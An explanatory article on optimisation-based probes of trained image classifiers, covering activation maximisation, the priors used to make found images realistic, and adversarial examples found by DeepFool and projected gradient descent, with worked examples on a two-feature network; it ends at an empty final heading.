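# Using optimisation to debug and understand the decisions of trained deep learning models

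## Searching for an input while the network stays fixed

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class of object. Its decision is the class with the highest logit. The network computes these scores through layers of simple components. A unit is a neuron, channel or other single component whose activation researchers can measure. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Reading the weights rarely reveals why the network makes a particular decision or which inputs it will get wrong.

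One way to study a trained network's decisions is to keep its weights fixed and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust an input until it has a chosen property. For instance, the input might make a certain unit respond as strongly as possible, or change the network's decision. Such a search is an optimisation-based probe, which is different from a "linear probe", a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. The resulting image or text is a found input, while natural inputs are those the network receives in ordinary use. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the technique to work by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues in 2009. The basic procedure has changed little since then. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to convolutional networks, long the standard design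 for images, and to a vision transformer, a newer design.

### Two gradients

A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has two input features, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 3, and a single score:

score = 3*a* + 4*b* − 5

A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no", so the decision boundary is the line where the score is 0. The case to explain, (2, 1), scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, which means "yes".

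Training and probing both rely on gradients but differ in which numbers the optimiser updates. A gradient lists how fast the score rises as each number in a set increases while the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights 3, 4 and −5. At the input (2, 1) this gradient is (2, 1, 1), and a step along it gives a different network. A probe uses the gradient with respect to *a* and *b*, which is (3, 4), and a step along it gives a different input to the same network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out that back-propagation, the standard method for computing gradients through many layers, serves both purposes.

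Suppose the optimiser raises the score by adding 0.1 times the gradient to the input at each step. The first step moves the input from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4) and raises the score from 5 to 7.5. Two more steps bring the input to (2.9, 2.2) and the score to 12.5. The fourth step would push *a* past its limit to 3.2, so the optimiser holds it at 3. The fifth reaches the corner (3, 3), where the score is 16. The search is trivial because this network's gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the optimiser has to recompute it after every step. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps for each image.

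### The general problem and its four open choices

Most such searches fit one form. With the weights fixed, find the input *x* that

maximises *J*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), subject to *x* lying in *C*

Here *J* is the objective, *R* is a penalty on inputs that the researcher wants to avoid, λ is the weight of that penalty, and *C* is the set of inputs that the search may return. The same form covers a search for the smallest change that reverses a decision. In that case, *J* is minus the distance from the starting case, and *C* contains only inputs on the other side of the decision boundary. The researcher must choose the objective, the search space, the prior and the algorithm, and each choice can alter the result.

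The objective determines what the search reveals about the network. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) used one algorithm, with nearly all its settings fixed, for three purposes. Rewarding a match with the network's internal response to a given photograph reconstructed the photograph from that response. Rewarding the activation of one unit produced a pattern that strongly activates it. Rewarding the units already active for a given photograph exaggerated the patterns in it. Small changes to the objective can also matter. Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's logit rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logits of the others.

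The optimiser can adjust an image without changing its pixels directly. Zhu and Cangelosi have it adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to an image, since a search over raw pixels tends to fill the result with fine noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that such a change of coordinates helps because it can change which of the many local optima the search reaches, even though the best inputs stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues search over the 4,096 numbers that control a generator, a second network trained to draw realistic images. This limits the search to images that the generator can draw.

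That restriction is already a prior, meaning a penalty, restriction or generator that steers the search towards plausible inputs. Simonyan and colleagues penalise the squared size of the image, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs the same penalty with the logarithm of the class probability. The results are mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. If the optimiser maximises 3*a* + 4*b* − 5 − (*a*² + *b*²) in the two-feature network, it ends at (1.5, 2) instead of (3, 3), and the score there is only 7.5. The whole difference comes from the penalty, since the network is the same. In the tutorial *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution* (2019), Vedaldi warned that a found image reflects the chosen prior as well as the network, and that a more beautiful picture may be less useful for diagnosis.

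The last choice is the algorithm. For a linear score, a formula gives the nearest point on the boundary directly. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply that formula repeatedly, each time to a linear approximation of the network around the current input. They note that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but it found much smaller changes than a method that takes a single gradient step. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.0019 of the size of the image, while the single-step method needed 0.047 to fool the network on 90% of images. Someone who had only the second figure would have thought the network about 25 times more robust than DeepFool showed it to be. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish gradient methods,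 which are heuristics, from exact solvers, which can guarantee that no better answer exists but struggle with large networks.

### Four questions about one decision

The two-feature network and the case (2, 1) are enough to show how far the answers can diverge.

| Question | What the optimiser does | Found input | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which input scores highest? | Maximises the score | (3, 3) | 16 |
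| What is the smallest change that reaches the boundary? | Minimises the distance from (2, 1) with the score at 0 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| What if only the first feature may change? | The same, with *b* held at 1 | (1/3, 1) | 0 |
| How different can an input be and still score the same? | Maximises the distance from (2, 1) with the score at 5 | (0, 2.5) | 5 |

The second row uses the formula from *DeepFool*, which multiplies the weights by minus the score and divides by their squared length. That gives −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), a move of length 1. This move ends at (1.4, 0.2), exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final move by 2% to make sure the decision flips.

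If *b* were a person's age and the decision concerned a loan, (1.4, 0.2) would be useless as advice. The answer in the third row would be relevant, though it requires a longer move of 5/3. The last row shows that the output alone doesn't determine the input, since every input on the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 10 scores 5. Deep networks have the same property. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered four different reconstructions of a photograph from the 1,000 numbers that one classifier computed for it in its last layer.

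The four answers are consistent, but none can replace another. For example, we can't tell from the input (3, 3) how close (2, 1) is to a reversal.

### Searching a dataset, and reading the gradient without a search

A simpler way to learn what activates a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the top scorers. Nguyen and colleagues list four drawbacks: the search must cover the whole collection for each unit; the most informative images may not be in it; a picture of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch; and it is hard to distil one description from many images. The third is perhaps the most serious. If the small network had a third feature *c* with a weight of 0, and *c* happened to be high in the data whenever *a* was, the top-scoring examples would all have a high *c* even though it has no effect on the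 score. A gradient search would leave *c* where it started, because its entry in the gradient is 0.

Dataset search still has the advantage of yielding varied examples across the whole range of activations, whereas an optimiser usually returns one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a scale with unrestricted optimisation at one end, dataset search at the other and increasingly strong priors in between. As a prior brings the search closer to real data, more of the data's misleading correlations return.

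Saliency maps are easier to confuse with probes, since they use the same gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of a class score at a given image, in a single backward pass, and display its magnitude at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The method involves no optimisation steps and produces no new input. For the case (2, 1) the map is (3, 4), so a small change to the second feature affects the score more than the same change to the first. The map does not show the boundary, the distance to it or any input across it. For a deep network, Vedaldi describes the map as a local linear approximation, and it may be wrong a short distance from the image. He also found that several maps of this kind looked about the same whether he computed them for the most active unit, the least active one or one picked at random.

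### Limitations, bugs and improvements

Researchers use these searches for three purposes. The first is to find a network's limitations. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. They also synthesised videos for a network that classifies activities, but the frames were in no sensible order. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network gave much the same labels as before, so it was evidently ignoring the order of events. In both cases, the synthesised inputs suggested a limitation, which the researchers then confirmed by testing the network on natural or lightly edited inputs.

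The second use is debugging, where the fault may lie in the surrounding code as much as in the network. As an example, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on images with the red, green and blue channels in the wrong order. The images found by the search had the wrong colours, which revealed an error that accuracy figures and saliency maps might never expose.

The third use is to suggest improvements. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the altered images their search found to the training data, and report that the network became markedly harder to fool.

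### Finding and failing to find

If a search finds an input on which the network fails, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input, regardless of how the search found it. This proves only that such an input exists. It does not show whether similar inputs occur in ordinary use, or whether the input is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes on natural inputs.

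A search that finds nothing proves much less. In the two-feature network, the inputs with a negative score fill a triangle that takes up about 11.6% of the allowed square. Someone who drew ten inputs at random would miss the triangle about 29% of the time, and might conclude that the network always answers "yes". *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states as a proposition that the failure of an attack does not imply robustness. The inference is valid only if the search was exhaustive or if any failures are guaranteed to take up some minimum amount of space. If any failures were guaranteed to fill at least a tenth of the square, a hundred random draws would miss them fewer than three times in 100,000. Such a guarantee is hard to obtain for a deep network with many thousands of input dimensions.

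Measurements are one-sided in the same way. Finding an input with a score of 12.5 proves that the maximum is at least 12.5, but the maximum could still be 16. Finding a reversal at distance 5/3 proves that the boundary is at most that far away, and in the example it is closer.

Exhaustive reasoning removes the asymmetry where it is feasible. For example, no change in *b* alone can turn (2, 1) into a "no". With *a* at 2, the score is 1 + 4*b*, and *b* cannot go below 0, so the score never drops below 1. A solver can do the equivalent for some networks, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) showed in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* with a classifier of handwritten digits. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that such proofs cover a specific set of examples and imply nothing about any other.

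Most searches on large networks are not exhaustive, but a failed search is still some evidence that the input does not exist. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares several heuristic searches with an exact solver, and argues that a sufficiently powerful heuristic can judge with great accuracy whether a network is robust around a given input, though without a formal guarantee. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the quality of the search, which researchers have often overestimated. Tjeng and colleagues describe a series of defences that seemed successful when published, because existing attacks had failed against them, but that new attacks later defeated.

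## The input that excites a unit most

Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen unit, or the logit of a class, respond as strongly as possible. Nguyen and colleagues compare the method to an experiment from the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel recorded a cell in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat different images. The cell fired most for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Hubel and Wiesel had to try images one at a time, but in an artificial network the gradient shows how to change every pixel at once to increase the response.

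### Gradient ascent on an image

The search usually starts from random noise. The network processes the noise image, which gives the unit's activation *a*(*x*). Back-propagation then computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the image, with one number for each of the 150,528 colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The optimiser adds a small multiple ε of this gradient to the image:

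new *x* = *x* + ε × (gradient of *a* at *x*)

It then repeats the cycle with the new image and stops after a fixed number of steps or once the activation passes a chosen level. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

For a class, the researcher has to decide between the logit and the probability. Maximising the logit can produce an image that suits several classes. An image that Nguyen and colleagues made for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to excite the unit for "impala" strongly too, because the animals look alike. Maximising the probability *s* avoids this but often works badly, and the formula for its gradient suggests a reason:

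gradient of *s* = *s* × (gradient of the class's own logit − probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients)

With 1,000 classes and a noise image, *s* may be about 0.001, which makes the first steps a thousand times smaller than they would be without that factor. Optimising the logarithm of *s* removes the factor, so Nguyen and colleagues prefer it. They suspect that the small steps caused the older failures, rather than the lowering of rival logits, which Simonyan and colleagues had blamed.

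Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced a version in 2009 that put almost no constraints on the image. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the classes of a large image classifier in 2013. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google released DeepDream, which excites all the units of a layer together and became known for its hallucinatory pictures. Google's *Feature Visualization* presented images for every channel of GoogLeNet in 2017. These images range from edges in the early layers, through textures and patterns, to parts of objects in the later ones. Most of the progress over these years came from better ways to keep the search away from meaningless images.

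### Why an unconstrained search returns noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran the bare procedure on the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network responded strongly to the resulting image and labelled it a bell pepper, although a person sees only fine, coloured noise.

The two-feature network from the last section shows how this happens. Let *a* be the strength of broad stripes in an image and *b* the strength of a fine checkerboard. Suppose that natural images contain stripes of any strength up to 3 but never a checkerboard stronger than 0.1. With the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, the best natural image is (3, 0.1), which scores 4.4. The optimiser isn't bound by this limit, so it finds the true maximum at (3, 3), which scores 16. The checkerboard contributes 12 of those points. Its weight of 4 did no harm in training because the training images contained so little checkerboard.

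A real image gives the optimiser many more fine patterns to exploit than broad ones. Any image is a sum of waves, and only about 0.6% of the waves in a 224 by 224 pixel image repeat ten times or fewer across it. The design of the network can add to the problem. Many networks apply a filter only at every second position, or keep one value from each small block, so some pixels feed into more computations than their neighbours. *Feature Visualization* shows that this puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. The paper suggests that the noise is closely related to adversarial examples, but acknowledges that its source is not fully understood.

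### Penalties, random shifts and other coordinates

The mildest remedy is a smoothness penalty. The researcher subtracts the total variation, a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image slightly after each step. In the two-feature network, subtracting 20*b*² lowers the best checkerboard strength from 3 to 0.1 and leaves the stripes at 3. Real penalties weaken edges along with the noise, because an edge also consists of large differences between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter reduces this side effect because it blurs an image but preserves its edges.

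Another method is to move, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that the optimiser maximises the average response over all these versions. A shift by one pixel swaps the light and dark squares of a checkerboard. If that changes the checkerboard's contribution from 4*b* to −4*b*, the two cancel on average, and adding the pattern does not raise the average response. Broad stripes hardly change under such a shift. *Feature Visualization* used mild settings: shifts of up to 16 pixels, then changes of scale of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and further shifts of up to 8 pixels.

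In a Fourier parametrisation, the optimiser adjusts waves instead of pixels, and a rescaling makes a step of the same size change the fine waves much less than the coarse ones. Suppose the optimiser in the small network adjusts *v* instead of *b*, with *b* = *v*/4. The gradient for *a* and *v* is (3, 1), so a step of 0.1 times the gradient raises *a* by 0.3 and *b* by only 0.025. Starting from (0, 0), ten steps lead to (3, 0.25), whereas ten steps in the original coordinates lead to (3, 3).

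After 120 steps, however, the rescaled search also reaches (3, 3). The change of coordinates therefore acts as a prior only if the search stops early or ends in a different local optimum. *Feature Visualization* does not establish which of these happens in practice, but it reports that the images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so its searches had not converged.

These three remedies worked well on the networks of the time, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that they don't work well on deeper ones. They used the Fourier method to produce images for the classes of a vision transformer, then averaged the wave strengths in those images. They found far more fine detail than in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Adding more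 random transformations did not remove this excess, which they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

### Searching only among plausible images

Penalties and shifts correct an image locally but do little for its overall arrangement, so an image for "bell pepper" may show pieces of pepper scattered over the picture. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may detect only shiny green skin and never have learned the shape of a whole pepper. Or it may have learned the shape, but a search that changes pixels one by one can more easily add another patch of skin.

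In 2016 they tried to overcome this with their image generator, which had learned to turn descriptions of images back into images. Each description consists of 4,096 numbers taken from one layer of CaffeNet. The gradient passes from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the description, so one step can change a whole object coherently. The images had more natural colours and a more sensible structure than earlier ones, but they varied little and resembled the nine photographs that excited each unit most. A later version produced more varied images by adding random noise at every step and a learned prior over the descriptions.

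Fel and colleagues wanted realistic images without a generator. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. They fix the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and let the optimiser choose only the phases. In symbols, with F⁻¹ for the operation that adds up the waves, the search is for the phases φ that

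maximise the average of *a*(τ(F⁻¹(*r* e^(iφ))))

where *r* holds the fixed magnitudes and τ is a random crop with some added noise. People recognise objects mainly from phase, which is one motive for this choice. The number of values to optimise falls by half, and the search can no longer pile up fine noise, because the total amount of fine detail is fixed in advance.

To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made 500 images per method and network, and ran six other classifiers on them. For images made from a ResNet, a convolutional network, the classifiers named the intended class for 82% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed magnitudes are a limitation, because showing what a unit detects, including a spurious feature, may require an image whose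 spectrum is unlike that of natural images. For example, if a unit responds to a fine mesh covering the whole picture, MACO cannot give the image more fine detail than the average photograph has.

### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with another method that has the same purpose. It uses 50 reference images, which are photographs of the class or, for an inner unit, the image patches that excite it most. The optimiser then adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those caused by the references.

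The comparison sorts each channel's responses before matching them. Suppose a channel responds with 5, 1 and 3 at three places in the found image, and its sorted responses to the reference photographs average 3, 2 and 1. The method pairs the largest with the largest and so on, so the targets are 3, 1 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, here (4 + 0 + 1)/3. A channel that responds strongly all over the image, as when one pattern repeats everywhere, gets a high loss unless it responds the same way to the photographs. For inner units, the method also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. Without this, grass could appear in an image for a unit that detects beaks, because birds often stand on grass.

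Görgün and colleagues measured how often the network and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, each assigned images found by optimisation to the intended class. For comparison, they also tested CLIP on photographs that the network had classified correctly. DeepInversion, an earlier method in the table, also uses feature statistics but maximises the class's logit as well. It has no entry for the vision transformer because it does not work with that design.

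| Images from | ResNet50: network itself | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: network itself | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

VITAL did less well on a second vision transformer, ViT-L-32, with 89.6% for the network itself and 56.0% for CLIP. The method also has trouble with complicated scenes such as an ambulance, and its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" on ViT-L-32 were not clear at all. Görgün and colleagues attribute a loss of local detail to matching distributions, which seems plausible because sorting a layer's activations discards their positions.

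The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with those that Fel and colleagues reported. In their tests, most other classifiers recognised MACO's images, but here ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of the images that MACO generated from ResNet50 itself. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, and each team's own method did best in its comparison. The ranking of VITAL above MACO is probably right given the size of the gap, but an independent comparison would be better evidence than either of these.

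In the same work, Görgün and colleagues took 90 inner units of ResNet50 and compared the responses to found images with the responses to the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. An image from the Fourier method excited the unit more than one of these photographs did in about 31% of comparisons. The figure was about 26% for MACO and about 56% for VITAL. The Fourier method and MACO both try to maximise a unit's response, but their images usually excited it less than the best photographs did, and so usually fell short of the unit's maximum.

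### What the network contributes and what the prior contributes

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that separates the two influences. They treat the search as a way of drawing images from a probability distribution, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image under the prior and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network gives to the class:

new *x* = *x* + ε₁ × gradient of log *p*(*y*|*x*) + ε₂ × gradient of log *p*(*x*) + random noise

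Setting ε₂ and the noise to zero gives the unconstrained search. A simple bell-curve prior shrinks the pixel values a little at each step. With a generator, the formula updates a description of the image instead of *x*. If a detail has no effect on the network's output, its first gradient is zero and its appearance depends only on the prior, so nobody should attribute that detail to the network. For example, a generator trained on photographs of zebras might add grass under the stripes even if grass has no effect on the network's output.

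There is some evidence that the network can override even a strong prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on images with swapped colour channels, and the images found for it had the wrong colours even though the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. They also used a generator trained on ImageNet to make images for networks that recognise scenes or human activities, and it produced recognisable scenes and activities. This generator could produce blurred and cut-up images too. When a prior can produce things that never occurred in its training data, the network has more influence over the image. Still, Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their survey that it is often unclear whether a given feature comes from the prior, the network or both.

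The cleanest way to test the prior's effect is to change the prior while keeping the network fixed. Görgün and colleagues did this by adding images from outside the class to VITAL's reference set. As they raised the number of such images from none to 20, the share of optimised images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50's accuracy on the optimised images stayed at about 99.9%, so by that measure roughly 19 percentage points of recognisability came from the references. When the team picked references at random, regardless of class or unit, the optimised images became incoherent.

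When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise that MACO normally uses, the class logit in a vision transformer rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from natural images of the class. They conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the logit. Realism makes these images easier to read, but anyone who uses them to debug a network may miss inputs that excite the unit more strongly.

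The strongest prior so far is probably FLUX, a large image generator. *ProDG* (2026) optimises prompts inside it to make typical images for a frozen classifier. The method is meant to explain classifiers whose training data are confidential, as in healthcare, and it needs no external images. But FLUX can draw a convincing example of almost anything, so a convincing picture is weak evidence about the classifier.

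### Weaker priors

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) optimises pixels directly, without a Fourier parametrisation or a generator. The search first adjusts random noise until the network gives every class about the same probability. It then maximises the logit of one class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and applying random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

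They judge the result by the activations inside the network rather than its looks. For 11 ImageNet classes, they compared each found image's activations with the average for 100 photographs of its class. The rank correlation was 0.54 for the found images and 0.50 for single photographs. Their three example images made with the Fourier method scored between 0.22 and 0.33, and they conclude that the Fourier parametrisation makes images unrepresentative of the class.

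That conclusion conflicts with *Feature Visualization*, which reports that the Fourier images looked much better. Both could be right, since an image can look better to a person and still cause unusual activations. But Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their random transformations to raise this correlation and did not do the same for the Fourier method, so their comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the parametrisation. It does show that a search with a weak prior need not end in noise, at least on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, both small by current standards.

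### Networks trained to resist small changes

Another way to get recognisable images is to change the network. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that a search has slightly altered to fool it, which reduces its response to faint patterns. In 2019 Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues found that such networks yield recognisable images with little or no prior, in work that included the paper *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Fel and colleagues, who cite this work, also associate the noise in found images with a network's lack of robustness.

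If adversarial training reduced the two-feature network's weight on the checkerboard from 4 to 0.2, ten plain gradient steps from (0, 0) would lead to (3, 0.2). This is about what the Fourier parametrisation achieved with the original weights, but the constraint is now in the network instead of the search.

This is a drawback for someone who wants to understand a particular network, because the clear images describe the adversarially trained network, and an ordinary network with the same design may still rely on the checkerboard. "No prior" can also be an overstatement. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and its search for a class begins with noise drawn from a distribution fitted to test images of that class. This noise can already contain the typical colours and rough layout of the class.

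### Units that respond to unrelated things

Even a perfect search returns only the single best image, but a unit may respond to more than one thing. In GoogLeNet, unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Someone who saw only the image with the highest activation would have no reason to suspect that the unit responds to anything else. Repeating the search from different random noise may not reveal the other things, because Nguyen and colleagues report that the results are often very similar.

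*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and adds a diversity term to the objective. For each image, this term measures how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same places, and it penalises pairs of images with similar measurements. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a cat, 8 to a car and 3 to an unrelated pattern, and the optimiser must choose three images. The penalty is μ for each pair of images showing the same thing.

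- Three cats score 30 − 3μ.
- Two cats and a car score 28 − μ.
- A cat, a car and the unrelated pattern score 21.

If μ is below 1, the optimiser returns three cats and no car. Between 1 and 7, the car appears. Above 7, the images also include a pattern that the unit barely responds to, which a reader may mistake for something the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* reports artefacts of this sort, such as eyes in images where they don't belong. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), Tagade and Rumbelow, who also use a diversity term, expect that a class with many natural features would need more images at once and careful tuning of the diversity weight.

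The diversity term can also correct a wrong first impression. For unit 143 in an earlier layer, mixed4a, a single search gave an image with two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that excite the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

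Görgün and colleagues separate a unit's meanings by collecting 1,000 image patches for it, sorting them into clusters and making one image per cluster. In ResNet50, they found one channel that responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, another to mattresses and racing cars, a third to abacuses and bell peppers, and a fourth to submarines, lotion and a songbird called the bulbul. MACO had produced only one image for each of these channels. Clustering needs no diversity weight and divides the meanings more naturally, but it can only find meanings that occur in the data. A search with a diversity term could in principle also find triggers that are absent from the data.

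### Vision transformers and SAE latents

*Feature Visualization* treats units like the one for cats, foxes and cars as a sign that neurons may be the wrong thing to examine. A network can also represent a concept by a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and activation maximisation works for a direction just as it does for a neuron. Meaningful directions are hard to find, however. In the paper's tests, random directions sometimes produced interpretable images, but less often than single neurons did.

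Later work lets an algorithm pick the directions. Görgün and colleagues made images for directions that CRAFT, a method that breaks activations down into recurring components, had found in ResNet50. The five most important for the class "rabbit" were the animal's face, ears and fur, along with grass and a surface. Grass was also among the top five for "German shepherd", and water among those for "bear". These look like spurious features, but confirming this would require testing whether removing the grass from photographs changes the decision. They also found that the class "pineapple" depended on a unit whose image shows a collection of fruit. They took this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples show such collections.

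Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components at a time. Each component is called an SAE latent. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) apply MACO to these latents. For a given photograph, they estimate which latents contributed most to the classifier's decision, take the top six and search for an image that maximises the sum of their activations. They then match that image with a short text, such as "whisker spots" for a cat.

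Before trusting the texts, they checked whether the classifier assigned the found images to the right class. On a vision transformer, it did so for 11% of the images made from neurons and 99% of those made from SAE latents. On another vision transformer, trained with a method called DINO, the figures were 8% and 89%. On convolutional networks, the rate was lower for latents than for neurons. It fell from 92% to 83% on ResNet-50, and from 79% to 48% on a DINO version of the same network.

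Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the way transformers combine features, which leaves several features entangled in each neuron. The figures fit that explanation, so searching for the input that excites a single neuron in a vision transformer may reveal little about the network's decisions. MACO was the same in both conditions and only the target changed, so the prior is probably not responsible for every failure on newer networks.

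The 99% does not measure faithfulness. Yamauchi and colleagues chose the six latents because they raised the score of the class in question, so an image that excites all six has a good chance of being assigned to that class, whether or not it excites them for the same reason the original photograph does. A latent can also have more than one meaning, and a single image would hide the others, as it does for a neuron.

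## Small changes that alter a decision and large ones that do not

Activation maximisation can produce images unlike any real photograph. Two other kinds of search use a natural image as a reference. One looks for a change to it that people can't see but that alters the network's decision. The other looks for an image that people no longer recognise but that causes the same response inside the network as the reference does. Both usually succeed on ordinary image classifiers, including those with high accuracy on test photographs.

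### The worst input within a small distance

An adversarial example is an input that a search has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Let *x* be an image with the correct label *y*, and let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The search looks for the change δ that

maximises *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. The result is an adversarial example if the network's decision on *x* + δ is wrong. This assumes that *y* remains the correct label after every permitted change, so ε has to be small. A common measure of size is the largest change to any one colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 1/255 lets each value move by one of the steps in an ordinary image file.

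Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), call the highest loss within the limit the adversarial loss. Their standard way of estimating it is projected gradient descent. Despite the name, the method climbs the loss when it looks for an adversarial example:

1. Start at the natural image, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
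3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. Also keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and perhaps start again from another random point.

The fourth step is the projection. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes the procedure as a multi-step variant of the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step.

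The two-feature network, with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5, gives (2, 1) a score of 5 and the answer "yes". Lowering both features raises the loss, so with ε = 0.8 and steps of 0.3, the search moves to (1.7, 0.7) and then (1.4, 0.4), where the score is 0.8. The next step would exceed the limit, so the projection stops it at (1.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.6 and the answer is "no". If ε were 0.7, the search would end at (1.3, 0.3) with a score of 0.1, and the answer would still be "yes".

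The result also depends on how the researcher measures size. If size is the largest change to either feature, the boundary is 5/7 away from (2, 1), at about (1.29, 0.29). If it is straight-line distance, the boundary is 1 away, at (1.4, 0.2). If it is the sum of the two changes, the boundary is 4/3 away, at about (1.67, 0), which lowers *a* only slightly and removes *b* entirely. Anyone who treats the direction of the change as an explanation of the decision would get three different explanations from one network.

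### How many tiny changes add up

A simple calculation shows why a change of 1/255 can matter. Suppose that a classifier's preference for "dog" over "cat" is a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 colour values, and that the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. The worst change moves each value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the sum, so it shifts the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

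If the score is the difference between the two logits, a lead of 5.9 means that the network assigns "dog" about 365 times the probability of "cat". The change would cancel that lead, although it alters each colour value by too little for a person to notice.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each colour value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift is 0.01 × 1/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015, which is almost 400 times smaller. A test that adds random noise to photographs may therefore miss errors that a gradient search finds easily.

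The choice of distance measure matters here too. Suppose the search may change a few colour values by any amount but must leave the rest alone. Each value can contribute at most 0.01, so a shift of 5.9 requires changing at least 590 values. That is only 0.4% of the values in the image, but a person might well notice the specks.

The figure of 5.9 depends on the assumed weights and the size of the image. With the same weights, a 32 by 32 pixel image would allow a shift of only 0.12. Deep networks also aren't linear, although close to a given image the gradient plays much the same role as the weights. More fundamentally, the calculation doesn't explain why training would produce a network whose score depends so much on faint patterns.

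### Features or bugs

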